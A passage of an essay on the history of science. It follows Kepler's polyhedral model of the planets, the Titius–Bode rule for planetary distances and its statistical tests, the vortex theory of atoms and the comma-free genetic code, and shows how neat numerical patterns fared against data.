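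Gingerich describes how slowly Kepler then reached the ellipse. Kepler calculated several points on the orbit of Mars and found that it bowed inwards from a circle. He tried an egg-shaped curve, but better calculations put the true path midway between the egg and the circle. The difference is small, because the orbit is only 0.4 per cent narrower than it is long. He also tried a "puffy-cheeked" curve, which would have matched Tycho's observations too, but he rejected it because of a mistake in his calculation. He settled on the ellipse when he thought magnetism could explain it, though that explanation was wrong.

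The eight-arcminute discrepancy therefore refuted one circular model, but the data did not single out the ellipse. Kepler published his first two laws in 1609: a planet moves on an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, and the line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times.

### Why the solids survived Tycho's data

A model of Mars's orbit predicts where the planet will appear on a given night, so an error larger than the errors of observation counts against it. Nobody used the solids to predict nightly positions, although an error of 5 per cent in Mars's distance can move its apparent position by about three degrees, more than twenty times the error that Kepler refused to accept. He compared the solids with calculated distances. In 1596 those distances came from Copernicus, and Kepler could blame a misfit on them.

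Kepler later worked out his own distances from Tycho's observations, which removed that excuse. In 1619 he admitted that the ratios of the distances did not wholly equal those of the solids, though he had "once dared to promise" that they would. He reported that with the cube's corners at Saturn's nearest distance, the cube's faces reached Jupiter's average distance instead of its farthest. The octahedron's faces cut deep into Mercury's shell. The dodecahedron and the icosahedron left gaps outside the Earth and Venus, and thickening the Earth's shell to include the Moon's orbit did not fill them.

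Kepler then added a spiky solid with twelve points, which he had named the echinus. When its points were placed at Mars's nearest distance from the Sun, the inner edges of its spikes touched a sphere at Venus's average distance. By modern figures, the match is accurate to 0.4 per cent, but it skips the Earth and adds a new solid to a theory that depended on there being only five.

Kepler explained the misfits by saying that God had used more than one principle. Each planet has a nearest and a farthest distance from the Sun, so two neighbours can be compared in four ways, and the five pairs of neighbours give twenty comparisons. Five solids could not determine all of these. He decided that harmony fixed the rest, and that the planets' fastest and slowest motions, as seen from the Sun, formed musical intervals.

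The harmonies needed exceptions too. Kepler derived the musical intervals from polygons that can be drawn with ruler and compass. The 15-sided polygon is one of these, but it would give an interval he did not want. *On Kepler's geometric approach to consonances* (Frauenfelder, 2024) calls Kepler's arguments for leaving it out "rather ad hoc".

In 1621 Kepler reissued the *Mysterium* with its text unchanged and many new notes. In one note, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he said he had once expected the solids to explain how far each orbit is off-centre but no longer did. He still believed that they fixed the number of planets and, approximately, their distances. After the data refuted his original, exact theory, he kept a looser version that was much harder to refute.

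### The third law

Kepler's 1619 book defending the solids also contained his third law, a³ = P², where P is a planet's period in years and a is its average distance from the Sun in units of the Earth's. Saturn's period is 29.46 years. Squaring that gives about 867.9, and the cube root of 867.9 is 9.54, which is Saturn's average distance. The solids are less accurate. Kepler placed a cube between the spheres of Jupiter and Saturn, and the radius of a cube's inner sphere is 0.577 times that of its outer one. Dividing Jupiter's farthest distance, 5.455, by 0.577 puts Saturn's nearest distance at 9.45, but it is actually 9.02.

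Kepler had looked for such a rule since 1596, when he supposed that from one planet to the next the period grows by twice the percentage that the distance does. For Jupiter and Saturn this gave a ratio of distances of 0.574. Copernicus's figure was 0.572, so the rule seemed excellent. But the true ratio is 0.545, and only better distances could show that the rule and Copernicus's figure were both wrong. For Mercury and Venus the match was worse, with the rule giving 0.563 against Copernicus's 0.500.

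Kepler thought of the correct rule on 8 March 1618, rejected it because of a mistake in his calculations, and returned to it on 15 May. In the passage INTERS reprints as *Astronomy and Speculation into the Celestial Harmonies*, he recalls that the rule agreed so well with his work on Tycho's observations that he feared he had assumed his conclusion. That was a sensible worry, but the law also holds for bodies he did not use to find it. Jupiter's moon Europa takes 2.007 times as long as Io to complete an orbit, so its distance from Jupiter should be 2.007^(2/3), or 1.591, times as great, which matches the observed ratio.

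Kepler's explanation of his third law was much weaker than the law itself. He made a planet's period depend on the length of its path, the strength of the Sun's push, and the planet's matter and volume. Path and push alone made the period grow as the square of the distance, rather than as the 3/2 power that the law requires. He therefore assumed that the planets' densities fall with distance by just the amount needed to correct the difference. Rowan and Doostan note that researchers who use software to find equations in data often take Kepler's laws as their model. Such software might well recover the third law from a table of distances and periods, but Kepler could not have learned from the table that his mechanism was wrong.

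### Uranus and Newton

The discovery of Uranus in 1781 ended Kepler's argument that there had to be six planets. There is no sixth regular solid to place between Saturn and Uranus, so adjusting the shells or harmonies could not help. His third law still held for the new planet. Uranus takes 84.0 years to orbit the Sun, so the law puts its average distance from the Sun at 84.0^(2/3), or 19.2, times Earth's, which agrees with observation.

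By then Isaac Newton had explained all three laws. A force that always points at the Sun makes a planet sweep out equal areas in equal times, however strong the force is. If the force weakens with the square of the distance, a closed orbit must be an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. The third law is easiest to derive for a circular orbit of radius r and period T. A planet of speed v accelerates towards the Sun at v²/r, and gravity supplies an acceleration of GM/r², where M is the Sun's mass and G is a constant. Since v = 2πr/T, setting the two equal gives

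T² = (4π²/GM)·r³

The same reasoning applies to things Kepler's laws do not cover. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as the Earth's surface is, so gravity should be 60², or 3,600, times weaker there. Dividing 9.8 metres per second squared by 3,600 gives 0.0027, the acceleration the Moon needs to stay in its orbit.

Newton's theory also showed that Kepler's laws are not exact. The planets pull on one another, which slightly distorts their ellipses, and a planet's own mass slightly changes its period. For Jupiter, which has about a thousandth of the Sun's mass, that change is roughly 0.05 per cent. Astronomers could now treat the laws as approximations and calculate their errors in advance, whereas Kepler had to find a new reason for each gap between orbits that the solids got wrong.

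Newton's equations don't fix the sizes of the orbits. A planet can circle the Sun at any distance if it has the right speed, and the actual distances depend on how the Solar System formed. The physicist Steven Weinberg, quoted in Diagonal Argument's *From Kepler to Ptolemy 17* (2025), called the orbits historical accidents but thought Kepler's question was reasonable for its time. In 1596 most people thought the Solar System was nearly the whole universe and had not changed since the Creation, so its measurements seemed fundamental.

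According to an essay published by PBS, the deepest beauty since Newton has been in the equations rather than in any one of their solutions, though some solutions, such as crystals and the lowest-energy states of atoms, are still highly symmetrical. Researchers have also found regular solids in small trained neural networks. Crystals and atoms become symmetrical by settling into low-energy states, but Kepler had no comparable process that would make the planets' orbits fit a cube.

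## The Titius–Bode rule for planetary distances

Newton's equations don't determine the planets' distances from the Sun, but eighteenth-century astronomers found a pattern in them. Their rule wasn't based on geometry or a physical force. Unlike Kepler's solids, it predicted the distances of undiscovered bodies, and two of its predictions were correct before one failed.

### Three constants and two exceptions

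With distances in units of the Earth's average distance from the Sun, the rule is

a = 0.4 + 0.3·2ⁿ

Venus has n = 0, the Earth n = 1, Mars n = 2, and so on outwards. Mercury has n = −∞, which makes the second term zero.

| Body | n | Rule | Actual distance | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | −∞ | 0.4 | 0.39 | +3% |
| Venus | 0 | 0.7 | 0.72 | −3% |
| Earth | 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0% |
| Mars | 2 | 1.6 | 1.52 | +5% |
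| Ceres (found 1801) | 3 | 2.8 | 2.77 | +1% |
| Jupiter | 4 | 5.2 | 5.20 | 0% |
| Saturn | 5 | 10.0 | 9.54 | +5% |
| Uranus (found 1781) | 6 | 19.6 | 19.2 | +2% |
| Neptune (found 1846) | 7 | 38.8 | 30.1 | +29% |

For the six planets then known, the rule used three constants (0.4, 0.3 and a doubling factor of 2) and needed two exceptions. One was the empty place at n = 3. The other was Mercury, which should have n = −1, but that would put it at 0.55, or 42 per cent too far out. Taken literally, the formula also allows infinitely many orbits between Mercury and Venus, at 0.55, 0.475, 0.4375 and so on.

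*Mendeléeff, Bode, and precognition*, a statistician's column, discounts the rule's good fit for Mercury, Venus and the Earth because the constants were chosen to fit them, but finds the exact match for Jupiter impressive. However, Jupiter's distance was already well known, so anyone looking for a formula could have discarded those that didn't match it. The column also applies the same kind of formula to other short lists of numbers. Several fit very well, but the gestation periods of ten mammals did so only after the whale and the elephant were left out.

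### Uranus and Ceres

An astronomy textbook by David Gregory had given the distances of the six planets as 4, 7, 10, 15, 52 and 95, with the Earth's set at 10. In 1766 Johann Titius added the doubling pattern, which put Mars at 16 and Saturn at 100, to his German translation of a book by the naturalist Charles Bonnet. He supposed that undiscovered moons of Mars occupied the gap at 28. Johann Bode repeated the pattern in a footnote in 1772, but he expected a planet there.

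In 1781 William Herschel discovered Uranus while surveying the stars. Its distance from the Sun turned out to be 19.2 astronomical units, and the next number in the series was 19.6. Bode then urged astronomers to look for the missing planet, and in 1800 a group of them divided the sky into zones to search. Before they could invite Giuseppe Piazzi in Palermo to join, he came across Ceres on 1 January 1801 while compiling a star catalogue. Ceres orbits at 2.77 astronomical units, and the rule gave 2.8.

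The rule predicted the distances of both Uranus and Ceres before they were discovered. A planet placed at random on a logarithmic scale beyond Saturn would have about a 6 per cent chance of falling as close to a number in the series as Uranus does. A body placed the same way between Mars and Jupiter would have about a 2 per cent chance of matching as closely as Ceres. The chance of both is roughly one in 900.

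The success with Ceres is less impressive than this suggests. A planet well clear of both Mars and Jupiter has to orbit near the middle of the gap between them, and the geometric mean of their distances from the Sun is 2.82 AU. Any rule that spaced the planets regularly would have given much the same answer. Ceres also has little more than 1 per cent of the Moon's mass, and it shares the gap with many other asteroids. Vesta, one of the largest, orbits at 2.36 AU.

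### Neptune

By the 1840s Uranus had strayed from its calculated path, and John Couch Adams in England and Urbain Le Verrier in France each tried to work out where an unseen planet must be to pull it off course. They had too many unknowns, so both started by assuming that the planet was about twice as far from the Sun as Uranus, as the rule implied. Johann Galle in Berlin found Neptune on 23 September 1846, within one degree of Le Verrier's predicted position.

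Le Verrier's final orbit had an average distance of 36.2 astronomical units, while Neptune's is 30.1. His calculation made up for the extra distance by making the planet about twice as heavy as Neptune and its orbit far less circular. This gave roughly the right pull on Uranus during the decades when the two planets were closest, so it also gave roughly the right direction to look. The rule had helped astronomers find Neptune, even though Neptune's actual distance refuted it.

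Pluto, discovered in 1930, is 39.5 astronomical units from the Sun, close to where the rule had put Neptune. Leaving out Neptune would therefore rescue the rule, but it would add another exception. In 1913 the astronomer Mary Blagg had tried a more thorough repair, replacing the doubling with a ratio of 1.7275 and adding a periodic correction derived from the observed distances. Her version put Neptune at 30.13, but besides the correction it needed four separate constants for each family of planets or moons.

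Archie Roy later reported that six bodies discovered after 1913 fitted Blagg's formula very closely. Four of these shared positions with objects she already knew about. For the other two, Pluto and Uranus's moon Miranda, the formula was off by about 6 per cent.

### How the null model decides the result

Statisticians then argued about whether the rule's successes could be luck. Hayes and Tremaine (1997) review the dispute in *Fitting random stable solar systems to Titius-Bode laws*. The dispute is about a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observed distances are if the rule is real than if they come from a null model.

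In 1969 I. J. Good compared the rule with a null model in which the planets fall at random on a logarithmic scale, so that a planet is as likely to be between 1 and 2 units from the Sun as between 10 and 20. He included the asteroid belt but left out Mercury, Neptune and Pluto, and applied a guessed penalty of a factor of five for leaving them out. He still found that the evidence favoured a real law by a factor of between 300 and 700. The final odds also depend on how likely a law seemed beforehand. With a factor of 500, someone who began by thinking a coincidence a thousand times more likely than a law should still favour coincidence by about two to one.

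Bradley Efron repeated the analysis in 1971 with a different null model, in which each gap between neighbouring planets has to be wider than the one inside it. The real gaps do widen from Venus to Neptune. The ratio fell to 8 to 5, and Efron concluded there was no compelling evidence for a law. He described fitting a three-parameter curve to ten points with three exceptions as a trip to "the far edge of the known world". In 1988 Conway and Zelenka used Efron's null model but ignored only Pluto, and got a ratio of about 1.

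The planetary distances and the formula were the same in 1969 and 1971. The ratio changed because its denominator is the probability of the observed distances under the null model, and the null model had changed. Hayes and Tremaine found that only 0.4 per cent of nine-planet systems scattered in Good's way have gaps that always widen. If the null model allows only those systems, each one becomes 250 times as probable, and the evidence for a law becomes 250 times weaker. Good and Efron used fewer bodies, so their factor was different, but a change of this kind can easily turn a ratio in the hundreds into one near 1.

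Both null models are poor. Good's includes systems in which two planets have almost the same orbit, which would not last. Efron's has no physical basis, as Hayes and Tremaine object. No known process always makes each gap between orbits wider than the last. Efron chose this condition because the Titius–Bode rule implies it, so his null model already contained much of the pattern he was testing.

### Random systems with room between the planets

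Hayes and Tremaine built a null model from something real planets must do, which is to stay out of one another's way. They measured the room a planet needs by its Hill radius, roughly the distance within which its own gravity matters more than the Sun's. For a planet of mass M at distance r from a Sun of mass M☉, this is

h = r·(M/3M☉)^(1/3)

Jupiter's Hill radius is about 7 per cent of its distance from the Sun, and the Earth's is about 1 per cent.

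Hayes and Tremaine used a computer to generate systems of nine planets, placed at random on a logarithmic scale between 0.2 and 50 times the Earth's distance from the Sun. They discarded any system in which two planets were too close, and tried nine versions of this rule, ranging from no limit to eight Hill radii around each planet. Some versions also accounted for how elongated the orbits are, or kept neighbours far enough apart that the inner planet completes at least three orbits for every two of the outer one. They collected 4,096 systems for each version. With the eight-radius limit, the computer generated an average of 2,820 systems for each one that passed.

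Spacing of this kind produces something like the Titius–Bode rule on its own, because the room a planet needs grows with its distance from the Sun. Suppose each planet keeps a zone clear from r(1 − V) to r(1 + V), where V is the same fraction for all of them. If the planets are packed as tightly as possible, the outer edge of one zone touches the inner edge of the next:

rᵢ(1 + V) = rᵢ₊₁(1 − V)

Each planet is then (1 + V)/(1 − V) times as far out as the one before. With V = 1/3, the ratio is exactly 2, and the distances run 1, 2, 4, 8. If the planets have more room than they need, the series is only approximate. The size of the ratio also needs no special explanation, because nine planets stretching from Mercury at 0.39 AU to Pluto at 39.5 AU must have an average ratio of about 1.78, regardless of how they got there.

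Hayes and Tremaine fitted each random system with the formula a + b·cⁱ, where i is a planet's place in the sequence and a, b and c are free parameters. They allowed the same exceptions that astronomers had allowed for our solar system. A fit could include one empty place in the widest gap and omit up to three planets. There are 1 + 9 + 36 + 84 = 130 ways to omit up to three of nine planets. They tried each with and without the empty place, which made 260 fits per system, and kept the best fit for each number of exceptions.

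With no exceptions allowed and no minimum spacing between planets, our Solar System fitted the rule clearly better than the average random one. This advantage disappeared as the required spacing increased. Without the empty place, between 15 and 70 per cent of random systems fitted better than ours, depending on the spacing and the number of ignored planets.

With one empty place and three planets ignored, our system's sum-of-squares error was 10 to 30 times smaller than the random average. But at least about 4 per cent of the random systems fitted better, and the likelihood ratio, calculated by Efron's method, never rose much above 5. This held even when the planets were scattered in Good's way. Good had guessed the penalty for ignoring three planets, whereas here every random system could drop the three that fitted worst.

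Hayes and Tremaine think our system's remaining advantage is unfair, because astronomers chose these exceptions to suit it. Its best fit leaves a gap between Mars and Jupiter and ignores Mercury, Neptune and Pluto, as the rule's history would suggest. Another system might fit best with two gaps and every planet included, which the test does not allow. The argument is persuasive, though they did not check it by trying other sets of exceptions. When they counted the asteroid belt as a planet and allowed no exceptions, our system came in the best 2 to 10 per cent, with a likelihood ratio between 1 and 8.

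They concluded that the rule reflects only a tendency for stable planetary systems to be regularly spaced. Their limits on spacing were probably too lenient, since other work suggests that planets like ours must be at least 13 Hill radii apart to stay stable for a billion years. They expected stricter limits to make the random systems fit the rule even better, but left that calculation to others.

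Unlike Good's, the random systems of Hayes and Tremaine share a constraint with real planets, much as a random-weight network shares the architecture of a trained one. Without such a comparison, a theorist can easily explain too much. In *Dynamical Derivation of Bode's Law*, Bass and Del Popolo use Newtonian mechanics to derive a single distance ratio, 1.795, at which neighbouring orbits are stable. This is close to the ratios for Jupiter and the asteroids (1.88) and for Saturn and Jupiter (1.83). But the ratio is only 1.38 for the Earth and Venus and 1.57 for Neptune and Uranus, and these planets' orbits have been stable for billions of years.

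### Planets around other stars

The Kepler space telescope found planets around other stars by detecting the slight dimming of a star when a planet passed in front of it. These discoveries let astronomers test the rule on other systems. They generally use a simpler version, in which each planet's orbital period is a fixed multiple of the previous planet's. This version has two free parameters, a starting period and a ratio, which astronomers fit separately for each system.

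Bovaird and Lineweaver (2013), in *Exoplanet Predictions Based on the Generalised Titius-Bode Relation*, found that most systems with at least four known planets fit the generalised relation better than the Solar System does. For systems that fitted worse, they assumed planets were missing and added enough to improve the fit. They predicted 141 new planets in 68 systems, 73 between known planets and 68 outside them.

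These predictions were published before anyone had looked for the planets. Huang and Bakos (2014), in *Testing the Titius-Bode law predictions for Kepler multi-planet systems*, searched Kepler data for 97 of them and found five. Many of the others could have been too small to detect, or could have orbits that never pass in front of their star. Allowing for this, they expected to find about 15, and at least 12 if their assumptions about the orbits were roughly right. With a different assumption about the number of small planets, they expected about 10, still twice what they found. They also discovered a planet that nobody had predicted in a system that had fitted the rule very well, and including it made the fit much worse.

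Huang and Bakos also found that inserting the predicted planets gave these systems far more neighbouring planets with periods close to a ratio of 3 to 2 than systems that needed no insertions. If the inserted planets existed, the two groups should look alike. The chance of so large a difference between two samples of the same kind was about 3 in 100 billion. This test doesn't depend on how many of the predicted planets are large enough to see, so it is probably stronger evidence against the insertions than the low count.

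Bovaird, Lineweaver and Jacobsen (2014), in *Using the Inclinations of Kepler Systems to Prioritize New Titius-Bode-Based Exoplanet Predictions*, then predicted 228 more planets in 151 systems. They picked out the 77 most likely to pass in front of their stars, and expected astronomers to detect about 15 per cent of those. Even if every prediction were correct, astronomers would miss about 65 of the 77, so failing to find a particular planet would be very weak evidence against the rule.

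Later studies have been more favourable. Lara, Cordero-Tercero and Allen (2020), in *The reliability of the Titius-Bode relation and its implications*, took 27 systems with at least five planets, fitted a series to four planets in each, and checked whether it predicted the rest. They added empty places to the series until the fit was as good as for the six planets Titius knew. A system counted as a success if the same places stayed empty when they added more planets to the fit, and the predicted periods were within 32 per cent of the real ones. By this standard, 21 of the 27 systems (78 per cent) were successes.

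In 18 of the 21 successful systems, the periods in the series are so close together that a planet with any period in the series' range would be within the 32 per cent margin of one of them. The empty places also make the series hard to refute. For the star 55 Cancri, an early fit used a period of 2.8 days for the innermost planet. Astronomers later corrected this to 0.74 days, and the new fit had another empty place, at 3.0 days.

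Lara and colleagues ran the same procedure on 900 random systems, and fewer than half succeeded. The rate was 26 per cent with the kind of random periods they thought most realistic. Krommydas and Scardigli (2023), in *Exponential distance relation (aka Titius-Bode rule) in extra solar planetary systems*, made a similar comparison between 32 real systems, including our own, and 4,000 random ones. They measured fit by R², which is 1 for a perfect straight line. The real systems averaged 0.966 and the random ones 0.905. Seven real systems scored below 0.95, and inserting one imaginary planet raised each of them above that level.

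Both studies set no minimum spacing between their random planets, so these comparisons don't answer Hayes and Tremaine's argument. They show that real systems are more regular than such random systems, which was already true of our own system in the 1997 experiment. Krommydas and Scardigli also drew periods evenly from zero to a maximum, so about half of their random planets had periods within a factor of two of that maximum. This crowds the planets together at one end of a logarithmic scale, which makes a straight line fit badly.

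Krommydas and Scardigli count the spacing experiment as evidence for their view, since it implies that a physical process makes the rule work. Both sides can therefore agree that planets are not scattered at random and that their influence on one another helps to explain why. They disagree about whether the rule should be called a law. To justify calling it one, real systems would have to fit the rule better than random systems whose planets keep the same minimum distance from their neighbours, and neither study made that comparison.

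## Vortex atoms and the comma-free genetic code: sound mathematics about the wrong thing

The Titius–Bode rule was a formula without a proof. The later theories of vortex atoms and the comma-free genetic code rested on mathematics that is still correct. Both theories were false because a proof only shows what follows from its assumptions, and atoms and genes did not meet those assumptions.

### Rings that cannot break

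In 1858 the German physicist Hermann von Helmholtz studied whirling motion in a perfect fluid, which has no friction and cannot be compressed. He proved that a thin tube of spinning fluid, like the core of a smoke ring, must either close on itself or end at the fluid's boundary. The tube's strength, which is its cross-sectional area multiplied by its rate of spin, is the same all along the tube and never changes. If the tube stretches until its cross-section halves, its spin doubles. Nothing can start or stop a vortex ring in a perfect fluid. Real smoke rings fade because air has friction.

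In January 1867 the Edinburgh physicist Peter Guthrie Tait showed some smoke rings to William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin. The rings bounced off one another and quivered like rubber. A few weeks later, Thomson proposed in *On Vortex Atoms* that a perfect fluid fills all space and that atoms are vortex rings in it. Many physicists came to identify this fluid with the ether, the medium they thought carried light. Thomson thought the usual alternative, an atom made of "infinitely strong and infinitely rigid pieces of matter", explained nothing because it assumed the properties that needed explaining.

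Helmholtz's theorem seemed to explain why atoms last. Different elements could be different knots or linked rings, because one vortex tube can never pass through another. The rings could also vibrate, which might explain why each element emits light of particular wavelengths. Sodium's yellow light consists of two almost equal wavelengths, so Kelvin suggested that a sodium atom was two nearly equal rings linked together. But he had chosen the linked rings to fit sodium's spectrum and could not calculate the spectrum from them, because he had worked out the vibrations only of an infinitely long, straight vortex.

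### Why the theory attracted able people

In *The Vortex Atom* (2002), the historian Helge Kragh counts more than a dozen British mathematicians and physicists, most of them trained at Cambridge, who worked on vortex motion in the last quarter of the nineteenth century. James Clerk Maxwell gave the best reason for their interest, which was that once a vortex atom was moving, the laws of the fluid fixed everything else about it. The theory therefore seemed to have almost no free parameters, whereas other theorists could invent a new force between atoms whenever they met a new fact.

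That is an excellent reason to work on a theory, but the advantage is real only if someone can do the calculations. Tait thought that a full analysis of one collision between two rings might occupy Europe's best mathematicians for two or three generations. Supporters could therefore blame any failure on the difficulty of the mathematics. The physicist Oliver Lodge called the theory beautiful and said one might almost dare to say it "deserves to be true".

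J. J. Thomson came closest to a numerical success. In an 1883 essay, he placed identical vortices at equal distances around a circle and calculated how they would respond to a small disturbance. Two to six vortices wobbled around their original positions, but with seven he found that the disturbance grew. He supposed that each vortex in an atom supplied one chemical bond, so no atom in a gas should bond to more than six others. Chemists then knew of no gas that broke this rule and only one, tungsten chloride, that reached the limit.

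The same scheme gave nitrogen only one bond, although it has three in ammonia. In 1896 the Irish physicist George FitzGerald still found the agreement on the number six "very striking", but it was a coincidence. Chemists later made iodine heptafluoride, in which one iodine atom holds seven fluorine atoms.

### How the theory escaped its tests

Tait wrote in 1876 that physicists must reject the vortex atom theory at once if it could not explain gravity. Nobody managed to explain gravity with it. William Hicks made the most serious attempt, with hollow vortices that attracted one another by pulsating, but his equations also implied a kind of negative matter that would repel ordinary matter.

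The rings' many vibrations made them promising for explaining spectra but unworkable as a model of gases. Maxwell pointed out that a ring able to vibrate in infinitely many ways would keep absorbing energy, so warming a gas of such rings would take an infinite amount of heat.

In 1883 Osborne Reynolds proposed what he called a crucial test of the vortex atom theory. J. J. Thomson had shown that vortex rings slow down as a gas gets hotter. Sound cannot travel faster than the molecules that carry it, so the theory implied that sound should travel more slowly in a hotter gas. But its speed rises as the square root of the absolute temperature.

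FitzGerald accepted that this counted against thin rings in a simple fluid, but suggested that the ether might be more complicated, or that atoms might be thick, spherical or worm-like vortices, some of which speed up when they gain energy. Hicks had already shown that hollow vortices could reproduce almost any feature of a spectrum. Kragh observes that such a theory could in principle accommodate chlorine's atomic weight, but could have accommodated any other weight just as well. Maxwell had admired the theory because it left nothing to adjust, but its supporters could now adjust the shape of the vortex, its core and the fluid around it.

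The theory was originally attractive because vortices seemed permanent, but this argument failed as well. Helmholtz's theorem guarantees that a vortex keeps its strength, but not its shape. A ring could stretch and tangle without breaking, and would then be no use as an atom. Kelvin tried for years to prove that a simple ring was stable. He seems to have given up around 1887, and later wrote that it was "essentially unstable". By about 1900 almost everyone had stopped working on the theory, in what Kragh calls "abandonment by exhaustion", although no experiment had ruled it out.

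Tait had meanwhile begun to classify knots, hoping to match them to the elements. He realized that only a complicated knot would have enough vibrations to produce a real spectrum, and asked, "What has become of all the simpler vortex atoms?" Tait's tables, which covered knots with up to ten crossings, took him ten years, according to *Kelvin's Vortex Theory of the Atom*. They remain important in knot theory, now a large branch of mathematics, because their correctness doesn't depend on what atoms are made of.

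### Three ways to get twenty

In the 1950s biologists faced a puzzle that looked purely mathematical. Genes are chains built from four kinds of chemical unit called bases. In RNA, the working copy of a gene, the bases are A, C, G and U. Proteins are chains built from 20 standard kinds of amino acid. Pairs of bases could specify only 4² = 16 amino acids, so the code probably used triplets. But there are 4³ = 64 triplets, and nobody knew why they should specify just 20 amino acids.

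The number 20 was partly a matter of judgement. The National Library of Medicine's *Defining the Genetic Coding Problem, 1954-1957* says that James Watson and Francis Crick compiled the list of 20 amino acids from scattered and confused information in the literature. Their list was right, and 20 became the target for every theory.

The physicist George Gamow had derived the number 20 first. In his "diamond code", each amino acid fitted into a gap between four bases of DNA, which has T in place of U. The left and right bases had to be a matching pair, either A with T or C with G. The top and bottom bases could be any two, and their order didn't matter, which allows 10 combinations, and 2 × 10 = 20. Neighbouring amino acids shared bases, so changing one base would change two or three amino acids. Roth, in *Deciphering the Genetic Code*, explains that this ruled the scheme out, because biochemists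 knew of insulins from different species that differed in only one amino acid.

By 1955 Gamow and Martynas Yčas had another code in which, according to *The Roots of Bioinformatics*, the order of the bases in a triplet did not matter. There are 4 such triplets with all three bases the same, 12 with two the same and 4 with all three different, which again makes 20. Crick's colleague Sydney Brenner recalled in an interview for *On Francis Crick, the genetic code, and a clever kid* (Goldstein, 2018) that if a scheme gave 20, people assumed "there has to be something in it".

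### The comma-free code

Crick, Griffith and Orgel (1956) derived the number 20 from a more interesting requirement in *Comma-less Codes*, a note for a small circle of researchers, and published the idea in 1957. Nothing in a chain of bases marks where one triplet ends and the next begins, so a cell that started reading one base late would get every triplet wrong. Crick and his colleagues therefore supposed that some triplets are "sense" and specify an amino acid, while the rest are "nonsense". They required that a chain give sense triplets only when the cell reads it from the right place, whatever the order of the amino acids.

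This requirement limits the number of sense triplets:

1. AAA cannot be sense. Two in a row would make AAAAAA, which also contains AAA in the wrong positions. The same applies to CCC, GGG and UUU, which leaves 60 triplets.
2. The 60 form 20 groups of three, in which each triplet is a rotation of the others, such as AGU, GUA and UAG. If AGU is sense, a chain may contain AGUAGU. That string also contains GUA and UAG, so both must be nonsense.
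3. Each group can therefore supply at most one sense triplet, which makes 20 at most.

The note also gave a rule that reaches the limit. With the bases in the order A, C, G, U, a triplet is sense if its middle base comes later than its first and no earlier than its third. Two such triplets have C in the middle, 6 have G and 12 have U, for a total of 20. For example, the sense triplets ACC, GUA and CGA join to make the string ACCGUACGA.

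| Reading starts at | Triplets | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First base | ACC, GUA, CGA | All sense |
| Second base | CCG, UAC | All nonsense |
| Third base | CGU, ACG | All nonsense |

The same happens with any string of sense triplets. Starting one base late gives triplets that begin with the middle and last bases of a sense triplet, so the new middle base is never later than the new first one, which breaks the rule. Starting two bases late gives triplets that end with the first two bases of a sense triplet, so the new third base is always later than the new middle one, which also breaks the rule.

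This is a better argument than Gamow's, because the requirement has a biological purpose and the result has no adjustable number. With m kinds of base, the limit is (m³ − m)/3, which is 8 for three bases, 20 for four and 40 for five. A code cannot always reach the limit. For pairs of bases, the same reasoning gives a limit of 6, but Crick and colleagues reported that only 5 are possible.

Crick, Griffith and Orgel were careful about what they had shown. They opened their 1956 note with Francis Bacon's warning that nature is subtler than argument, and ended it by saying that the idea might have some biological importance but "in any case it makes a nice problem". In their 1957 paper, which Roth quotes, they called their assumptions "too precarious for us to feel much confidence" in the code on theoretical grounds, and asked for direct experimental support. Crick wrote in 1958 that the idea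 might be "complete nonsense" or "the heart of the matter". Others were less cautious, and Roth reports that the code dominated thinking in the field for several years.

### A chain of U

Two researchers outside Crick's circle, Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei of the US National Institutes of Health, ran the test. According to Sharrer's *Nirenberg's Genetic Code Chart, 1961-66*, Matthaei put an artificial RNA made only of U into 20 test tubes on 27 May 1961. Each tube held a different radioactive amino acid and a bacterial extract that could make proteins. The tube with phenylalanine gave a radioactive product.

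Nirenberg and Matthaei (1961), in *The Dependence of Cell-Free Protein Synthesis in E. coli*, measured how much radioactive phenylalanine went into protein. They counted 44 decays per minute per milligram of protein without artificial RNA, and 39,800 with artificial RNA made only of U. RNA made only of A gave 50, and RNA made only of C gave 38, so the effect was specific to U.

In a chain of U, every triplet is UUU wherever reading begins. Comma-free codes can differ in which triplet they take from each group of three, but none can include UUU, so the experiment refuted them all. *Understanding biochemistry* describes similar experiments in which chains of C produced chains of the amino acid proline, and chains of A produced chains of lysine. Those results showed that CCC and AAA, which a comma-free code also forbids, specify amino acids too.

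Reynolds's objection to vortex atoms also rested on a conflict with measurement, but FitzGerald could answer it by choosing another kind of vortex. Crick and his colleagues could not adjust their code in this way, because the ban on UUU followed from the requirement that made the code attractive. Their theory lasted about five years, and the vortex atom about thirty. A chemist could have used the comma-free code to predict an experiment's outcome without solving any equations, whereas the vortex theorists never calculated the spectrum or weight of even a hydrogen atom.

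### The code that cells use

In the actual code, 61 of the 64 triplets specify an amino acid and the other three end the chain. Methionine and tryptophan have one triplet each, and the other amino acids have two to six. The cell finds a starting point, usually the triplet AUG, and counts in threes from there. The 1956 note had mentioned this kind of solution, in which amino acids fill their places in order from one end. With no evidence either way, it developed the comma-free alternative.

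The comma-free code would have been a workable way to encode proteins in genes, just as an algorithm can solve a neural network's task without being the one the network uses. But it would have been fragile. Each of its 20 triplets can change in nine ways if one base is wrong. In the version above, 80 of those 180 changes produce nonsense and the other 100 produce the wrong amino acid. In the actual code, 134 of the 549 possible changes leave the amino acid the same, and only 23 end the chain early. Hayes's *Ode to the Code* describes a 1969 computer study in which Cynthia Alff-Steinberger compared the natural code with 200 random ones that kept some of its statistical properties. The natural code was more resistant to errors than a typical random code. Theorists trying to explain the number 20 had not been looking for this advantage.

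Nothing in the actual code requires 20 amino acids. Some organisms use a twenty-first or twenty-second, and 61 triplets could specify many more. The diamond code, the code that ignored order and the comma-free code all gave 20, and at most one of them could have been right, so matching that number was not strong evidence for any of them. Theorists also knew the number before they started and had little reason to publish a scheme that gave 19 or 23. Kepler likewise knew of six planets before he tried to explain why there were six.

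Comma-free codes, like knots, still interest mathematicians. *Equivalence classes of circular codes induced by permutation groups* describes how researchers extended them to words of any length and alphabets of any size. It also covers the use of related codes in the theory of frame synchronisation, the task of finding where each block begins in a stream of data.

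## Balmer's formula and Prout's hypothesis: neat patterns that proved real

Three schemes gave the number 20 for the genetic code, and all three were wrong. But dismissing every neat, unexplained numerical pattern would be a mistake. Johann Balmer's formula for the wavelengths of light that hydrogen emits went unexplained for 28 years, until Niels Bohr derived it from constants that other experiments had measured. William Prout's idea that atoms weigh whole multiples of hydrogen looked false for most of a century but turned out to be largely right.
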